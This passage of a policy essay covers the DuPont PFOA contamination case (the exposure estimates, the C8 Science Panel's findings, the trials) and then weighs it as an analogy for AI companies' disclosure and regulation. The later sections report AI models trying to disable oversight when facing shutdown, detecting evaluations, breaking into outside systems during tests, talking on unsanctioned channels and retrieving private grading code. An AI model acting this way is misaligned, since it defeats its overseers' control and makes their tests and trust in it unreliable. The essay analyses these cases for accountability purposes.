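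The researchers could check the model's estimates only against the 2005–2006 blood tests. For 45,276 people who had never worked for DuPont, the model predicted a median of 14.2 ppb, but the measured median was 24.3 ppb. It was better at ranking people than at predicting their levels, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match). For the 1,074 people with a stable home and workplace and a known water intake, the correlation rose to 0.82. The cancer studies mainly needed the ranking, because they compared more exposed people with less exposed ones. But a good match in 2005 doesn't prove that the model was right about 1965. Shin, Vieira and colleagues also reported in an *Erratum* (2013) that their water figures for four districts were inconsistent with those in another of their papers.

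### Six probable links

The panel announced its findings in 2011 and 2012. It found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions:

- high cholesterol
- ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease
- thyroid disease
- testicular cancer
- kidney cancer
- high blood pressure caused by pregnancy

The C8 Science Panel found no probable link with birth defects, the danger that had worried DuPont's doctors in 1981. It also found none with coronary artery disease, liver disease, chronic kidney disease, ordinary high blood pressure or any of the other 19 types of cancer it examined. The finding on birth defects is less reassuring than the one on heart disease, because particular defects are rare and even a large study will contain few cases.

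The main cancer study followed 32,254 adults, about a ninth of whom had worked at the plant. Researchers interviewed residents and workers between 2008 and 2011 and checked reported diseases against medical records and registries (Winquist, Lally and colleagues, 2013, *Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects*). They confirmed only 22 of the 383 reported cervical cancers, possibly because women had mistaken abnormal smear test results for cancer.

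*Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults* (Barry, Winquist and Steenland, 2013) then divided the confirmed cases into four groups by the sum of each person's estimated yearly blood levels. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare each group's cancer rate with that of the least exposed group. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

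| Estimated exposure | Kidney cancer (105 cases) | Testicular cancer (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second quarter | 1.23 (0.70–2.17) | 1.04 (0.26–4.22) |
| Third quarter | 1.48 (0.84–2.60) | 1.91 (0.47–7.75) |
| Highest quarter | 1.58 (0.88–2.84) | 3.17 (0.75–13.45) |

The figures in both columns rise with exposure, as they would if PFOA caused the cancers. But every interval includes 1, the value that indicates no difference, and the testicular figures are based on 17 men. The kidney figure for the most exposed quarter is also below the doubling that Shapira and Zingales applied to all residents when they estimated health costs.

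The panel also had evidence from Vieira, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), whose *Perfluorooctanoic Acid Exposure and Cancer Outcomes in a Contaminated Community* compared cancer cases across Ohio and West Virginia counties. The odds of kidney cancer were about twice as high in the two most exposed groups in Ohio (confidence intervals of 1.0–3.9 and 1.3–3.2), with no increase at lower exposures. Testicular cancer had the largest increase. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) puts it at three to nearly seven times the unexposed rate, depending on the method, but the most exposed group contained only six cases. The two studies' findings are also not independent, because seven of the ten confirmed testicular cases from Ohio in the first study appeared in the second.

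Some results weighed against a link between PFOA and these cancers. Residents had slightly less testicular cancer than Americans in general, and no confirmed new cases appeared after 2005–2006, although the panel expected about five. The association with kidney cancer was weaker among workers than among other residents, even though workers had much more PFOA in their blood. It also shrank when researchers left out exposure in the ten years before diagnosis, which is the least likely to have caused a slow-growing tumour.

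The decision on thyroid cancer shows how much the panel relied on judgement. The hazard ratio for thyroid cancer in the highest quarter was 1.73, slightly higher than for kidney cancer, though with a wider confidence interval (0.85–3.54). Yet the panel accepted only the kidney link, because a study of DuPont workers' deaths had found more kidney cancer in the most exposed group, while neither animal experiments nor the geographic study suggested that PFOA caused thyroid cancer. That is a reasonable way to weigh mixed evidence, but three other experts could have decided differently.

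### How far the findings can be trusted

All of these studies were observational, so the researchers did not control who drank contaminated water. They adjusted for smoking, alcohol, education and age, but people in Little Hocking may still have differed from people in Mason County in ways that nobody recorded. The panel also analyzed 21 cancers in several ways, so a few patterns would appear by chance. For example, Barry and colleagues found slightly less breast cancer at higher exposures, which few people would take as evidence that PFOA prevents it.

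The study was also limited because nearly all participants had to be alive in 2005. Only about 70% of kidney cancer patients survive five years, so it missed many earlier cases. If the most exposed patients were more likely to die, the study understated the risk. It could also have overstated the risk if highly exposed people with cancer were especially keen to join. When the panel tried to avoid these problems by counting only cancers that appeared after enrolment, the kidney cancer trend disappeared, but only 32 cases remained.

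"Probable link" meant that a connection between PFOA and a disease was more likely than not among class members. That is close to the test in a civil trial, but scientists usually require much stronger evidence before they call something a cause. Steenland himself said the findings were not absolute proof, according to SEJ's *C8 Linked To Thyroid, Bowel Disease*. Harry Deitzler, one of the residents' lawyers, overstated the findings when he told the West Virginia Record that they "leave no doubt" that PFOA had caused serious disease.

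### What later research changed

The panel's three members reviewed the evidence again with colleagues in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). They called the case for kidney and testicular cancer "supportive but not definitive". They thought the evidence on thyroid disease had weakened, partly because a study of a contaminated Swedish community found no trend. They also saw good evidence that PFOA affects the immune response, an effect that was not among the six links.

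The cholesterol finding has held up best. The panel's researchers found the association even when they used exposure estimated from drinking water, which doesn't depend on how fast a person's body clears PFOA. This addresses critics' plausible objection that people who clear PFOA slowly might also clear cholesterol slowly, so the two would rise together without one causing the other. In 560 adults whom they tested twice, cholesterol tended to fall along with PFOA or PFOS, a related chemical. Oddly, the researchers found no increase in heart disease.

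In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, put PFOA in its highest category, "carcinogenic to humans". The agency relied on animal experiments and on evidence of how PFOA acts in the body. It rated the evidence from human cancer studies as "limited", so the classification is not a clear vindication of the panel. The category describes how sure the agency is that a substance can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes.

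Whether PFOA causes kidney cancer remains in dispute. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* (Boston, Keck and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the human studies and concluded that they support "no causal relationship" with kidney cancer or thyroid disease. Its authors work for Roux, a consulting firm, and wrote it with the coming lawsuits over PFAS in firefighting foam in mind. The newer results do conflict. In one study of 324 patients, the odds of kidney cancer rose by 68% with each doubling of PFOA in the blood, after adjustment for other PFAS (odds ratio 1.68, interval 1.07–2.63). The same investigators then studied 428 patients in Hawaii and California and found no association (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.67–1.18).

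But these results don't rule out an effect. A combined analysis that Boston and colleagues count against the link put the increase in risk at 23%, with an interval from a 1% decrease to a 51% increase. Studies of the general population also include few people with as much PFOA in their blood as the residents of Little Hocking, so they could easily miss an effect that appears only at high exposure. The link with kidney cancer is still plausible, though less certain than the 2012 finding suggested.

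In April 2024 EPA set the first enforceable national limit for PFOA in drinking water, at 4 parts per trillion (0.004 ppb). DuPont's 1991 internal guideline was 250 times higher, and West Virginia's 2002 threshold was 37,500 times higher. The new limit is close to the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure reliably, so water slightly above it is not necessarily dangerous.

Water suppliers originally had until 2029 to comply with EPA's limit of 4 parts per trillion. In May 2025, EPA said it planned to allow more time, according to NCC Washington Report's *EPA Announces Implementation Delay for PFAS Regulations* (2025). A year later, EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) proposed a deadline of April 2031 for suppliers that ask for one, without changing the limit. Suppliers with more than 12 parts per trillion would have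 to reduce their levels to qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*. At the same time, EPA proposed dropping its limits on four other PFAS.

### From probable links to verdicts

After the panel finished, about 3,500 class members with one of the six conditions sued DuPont, and a federal court in Ohio handled their cases together. Each of them would normally have had to prove both that PFOA can cause the disease and that it caused theirs, but the 2004 settlement meant they didn't have to prove that PFOA can cause it. Judge Edmund Sargus also ruled that the panel's findings covered every class member, so DuPont could not argue that a particular person had drunk too little PFOA to cause the disease.

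This gave some plaintiffs a stronger case than the science did, because the geographic study had found no increase in kidney cancer at lower exposures. But class members with liver cancer lost their claims, because the settlement treated a lack of evidence in the same way as evidence of safety. The panel wrote that the evidence for rare and fatal cancers "remains inadequate", and its main study had confirmed only ten liver cancers.

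DuPont could still argue that something else had caused a plaintiff's illness. In the first trial it blamed Carla Bartlett's kidney cancer on obesity, and the jury disagreed. Three juries reached verdicts before the general settlement:

| Verdict | Plaintiff and disease | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Carla Bartlett, kidney cancer | $1.6 million | None |
| July 2016 | David Freeman, testicular cancer | $5.1 million | $0.5 million |
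| December 2016 and January 2017 | Kenneth Vigneron, testicular cancer | $2 million | $10.5 million |

Punitive damages required proof that DuPont had acted with malice, which in Ohio includes consciously disregarding a great risk to other people. The plaintiffs relied on the internal documents to prove this, because the health studies, in which three scientists found a link in 2012, could not show what managers knew in 1984. After weeks of evidence, Bartlett's jury found DuPont negligent but not malicious, while the next two juries found malice.

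In February 2017, DuPont and Chemours agreed to pay $670.7 million, split equally, to settle the roughly 3,500 claims. DuPont denied wrongdoing. The settlement averaged about $190,000 per claim before legal fees, far less than any of the three juries had awarded.

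## How the case is used in arguments about AI companies

Rob Bilott has taken part in the comparison with AI himself. In April 2025 he was a guest on *Your Undivided Attention*, the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry. The episode notes, *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), are mainly about irreversible harm. In them, the Center warns that people respond badly to slow, invisible dangers and that AI may soon be too entangled in society to undo. It also reports that Bilott mentioned recent EPA rules requiring tests of new chemicals before approval, which the Trump administration planned to roll back. PFOA, as an older chemical, was never tested this way.

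Miranda Bogen puts more weight on concealment in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). She opens with DuPont's suppressed rat studies and warns that evidence gathered inside AI companies may also stay private for years. Most of her essay is about who decides how to measure a risk. In the 1970s and 1980s, US agencies reached very different estimates from the same studies of asbestos and formaldehyde because they made different statistical assumptions. Bogen concludes that whoever controls such assumptions controls the result. She does not use the example of the West Virginia team that replaced DuPont's 1 ppb guideline with a threshold of 150 ppb, though it would have been a good one.

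Bogen concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The list of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while the number of AI models keeps growing and a small change can make a model much less safe. Restricting systems that produce text can also restrict speech, which regulating industrial chemicals does not. Bogen does not mention that later research did not support some of DuPont's early warnings. For example, she cites the company's evidence on birth defects, but the C8 Science Panel later found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects.

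*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, makes a similar argument using the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns that cast doubt on them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also know the most about their products' risks, so the report favours rules that make them disclose what they know. But Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

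Tobacco and PFOA are different precedents. By 1954, outside researchers had published strong evidence that smoking was harmful, so the cigarette companies had to dispute it. DuPont mostly kept quiet, because little research on PFOA was public. The argument that AI developers could repeat DuPont's conduct therefore depends on three claims: the developers have evidence that nobody else has, they benefit from withholding it, and the harm appears too late for outsiders to correct.

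### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders can test a released AI model as soon as they have access to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, tried to win at chess by hacking the software around the game. DuPont's neighbours had no similar opportunity because they did not know to test their water for PFOA.

The comparison with PFOA fits models that a company uses only internally much better than it fits public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than the public versions. Some comply with any request. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. By contrast, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must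 send trial results to the regulator before a drug goes on sale.

Even invited testers may see only part of the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public products and public information. When a developer grants deeper access, it can influence what the testers examine and when, and whether they publish. Readers often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and so stand to benefit from more outside testing, but their description of current practice is plausible.

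Axios reported in November 2026, in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", that many staff at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. The report is weak evidence of concealment, because staff disagreed about whether the problem was fixable and both companies responded publicly. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The report is better evidence of an information monopoly, because outsiders cannot examine the models that worry the staff.

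### Whether silence pays

In 2024 news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a broad confidentiality agreement and losing shares they had already earned. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the agreement would have barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Current and former employees responded with an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI, and their lawyers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms.

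The agreements prove that OpenAI had a means of buying silence and used it, but not that it was hiding a particular danger, since companies also use such terms to avoid bad press and protect trade secrets. Similarly, the people who signed the letter asking for a right to warn probably feel restricted, but their request does not show what they know.

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the release breaks no law, the statute does not protect an employee who tells the government.

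Fines for not reporting AI risks are small. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. If reporting a bad test result would delay a product and cost the company $2 million, the fine alone would not deter it from staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught. Lawsuits and lost customers could make silence cost more than reporting.

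AI developers may also gain from disclosure in a way that DuPont could not. Evidence that a model is dangerously capable may impress customers and investors, whereas evidence that PFOA was toxic would not have helped to sell pans. This may be one reason why AI developers publish some alarming findings, while DuPont published nothing comparable about PFOA. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It had earlier reported that its o1 model, when given information suggesting that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests.

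### What companies have disclosed

Some of the best evidence against the parallel is a 2026 incident whose details were published within two months, whereas DuPont's tap water results took seventeen years to reach EPA. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

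Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), it judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt by them to conceal what they did. That finding covers the models' conduct, not the company's, and Anthropic was assessing its own models.

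These reports show that AI companies do not hide everything. They are weaker evidence of what a company does with bad news that only it knows, because each incident reached an outside organisation that might have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's account of 19 July is better evidence of this. In "AI #195", Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes the company as saying that five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI could have kept that quiet more easily, although the wider attack was already attracting scrutiny.

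In *Unmitigated?*, published in late 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each one acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

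The gap is striking, but it does not measure how much companies conceal. Saeri and colleagues note that a company may recognise and manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk without acting on it. The sample also omits several leading developers because they are not publicly listed.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. In 50% of cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. The 50% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they counted the disclosure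 of any AI harm as a match, it fell to 26%.

These omissions may be legal, because US companies have to tell investors only about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. More importantly, Allmendinger and colleagues took their incidents from public databases, so outsiders already knew about all of them. A finding known only inside the company, like DuPont's umbilical cord blood results, could not have been included. Although the study shows that financial filings are a poor record of harm to the public, it cannot measure how much AI companies hide.

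### General warnings and specific findings

DuPont did not warn its neighbours about PFOA, but AI developers say publicly that their technology could be very dangerous, and many have published frameworks describing what they will do if a model passes a risk threshold. It is therefore hard to accuse them of hiding the general idea that AI is risky.

AI companies could still hide particular results, as DuPont did when it gave EPA its rat data on whether PFOA crosses the placenta but withheld its human data. To make a similar case against an AI company, a critic would need a dated internal finding and a later public statement that omitted it. The employee accounts, incident reports and disclosure studies do not contain that evidence. In DuPont's case, it emerged only through legal discovery, decades later, so its absence now is weak evidence that AI companies have nothing to hide.

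A harder objection is that many AI risks are forecasts. DuPont could measure enlarged livers and contaminated water, while a developer worried about losing control of a future model has mostly predictions and tests in artificial settings. Bommasani and colleagues say that none of the deceptive behaviour they describe is likely to pose an immediate risk. They also report that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so test results could be too reassuring, a problem toxicologists do not have when testing on rats.

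But a company can conceal a forecast too. Bommasani and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. DuPont's high-dose animal tests also needed interpretation. Similarly, an AI test result records what happened under unusual conditions, and experts may disagree about what it means for ordinary use. That is a reason to let outside experts see the result, and to avoid treating every unpublished test as a hidden danger.

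### How late the harm appears

PFOA harmed people slowly, and the delay protected DuPont. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputational damage deters misconduct when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when the harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. AI can cause both kinds of harm.

The attack on Hugging Face was fast and had an obvious victim. California sued OpenAI about four months later ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The lawsuit may fail, but California filed it before a generation of managers had retired, and a prompt penalty would keep most of its deterrent value.

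Bogen's example of an automated hiring system is closer to the PFOA case. If the system always ranks certain applicants a little lower, none of them can tell, and the harm becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions. The employer or developer may be the only one with the records. The parallel with DuPont is strong, although the harm is very different from the catastrophes that dominate debate about frontier models.

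Some harms are hard to reverse even when nobody hides anything. Researchers had published warnings about poor computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day, yet the underlying weaknesses survived into the commercial internet. Bommasani and colleagues use this history to argue for adopting safer designs early. The history also suggests that disclosure alone would not deal with the entanglement that worries the Center for Humane Technology.

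### Which remedies would have caught DuPont

Shapira and Zingales doubt that bigger fines are the answer, because they also give a company more reason to hide evidence. They put more weight on imposing penalties sooner. If DuPont had paid its penalties ten years earlier, the break-even probability of getting caught would have fallen from 19% to 7.4%.

Three US states have passed laws that could bring evidence out of AI companies sooner. The table draws on Kwon and Casper, the Institute for Law & AI, The Paypers, and Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

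| Law | Takes effect | Employees who report dangers | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Protects certain employees | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No protection in the Act | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | A separate state law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" | Yearly audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Neither deadline would have made much difference to DuPont, because Section 8(e) already required the company to report "immediately" and it decided it had nothing to report. Both laws also require regular summaries of the risks from internal models, but Kwon and Casper note that developers do not have to hand over the underlying test data and that no independent party checks the summaries.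 Under a similar rule in 1984, DuPont would probably have submitted a summary much like the reassuring one it wrote of its own meeting.

Whistleblower protection might have helped, since many DuPont scientists and lawyers knew about PFOA. But an early draft of SB 53 covered only reports of a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm would come through certain kinds of event. A DuPont employee in 1984 would have struggled to meet this test, though the Illinois wording would have been easier to satisfy.

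Protecting whistleblowers may also not be enough when one company dominates the local job market. One DuPont insider later admitted that he kept quiet because his salary supported his family. Shapira and Zingales therefore propose paying people who expose pollution, as the US government already does for some kinds of fraud. They suspect that someone at DuPont would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars.

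The actual reward might have been much smaller. Under the cited fraud law, an informant who sues successfully gets 15% of the penalty. That would have been about $1.5 million of DuPont's $10.25 million civil penalty, and only the theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million would have produced a reward in the tens of millions. For a first violation of the RAISE Act, the same share would be at most $150,000, which may be less than an AI employee stands to lose in shares. Existing programmes are also paying less. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), SEC payments to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

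Stronger duties on directors would address a different weakness, the board's apparent absence from the PFOA decision. Shapira and Zingales want courts to treat missing records about a company's central risks as evidence against its directors, which would give directors a reason to ask awkward questions. But shareholders usually sue after a scandal breaks, so the threat of a lawsuit might not have worried directors much in 1984. A 2025 change to Delaware law has also made it harder for shareholders to obtain internal documents.

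The proposed tax on secret settlements would have done little to expose DuPont initially, because nobody had sued it over PFOA before the Tennants. It would mainly help later victims. For AI developers, limits on confidentiality agreements with staff may matter more, since employees are likely to know about a dangerous internal model long before anyone has a reason to sue.

An independent audit would have had the best chance of catching DuPont. An auditor with full access to its laboratory could have found the cord blood results in 1981 and the tap water results in 1984. EPA's 1990s amnesty relied on companies to search their own files, and it did not lead DuPont to disclose the cord blood results.

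An auditor would have needed to see DuPont's raw results, not just its incomplete summaries. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of AI audit, and at the lower levels auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest level could rule out serious deception, and it is not yet feasible. How much the Illinois audits reveal will therefore depend on whether auditors can choose which files and models to examine.
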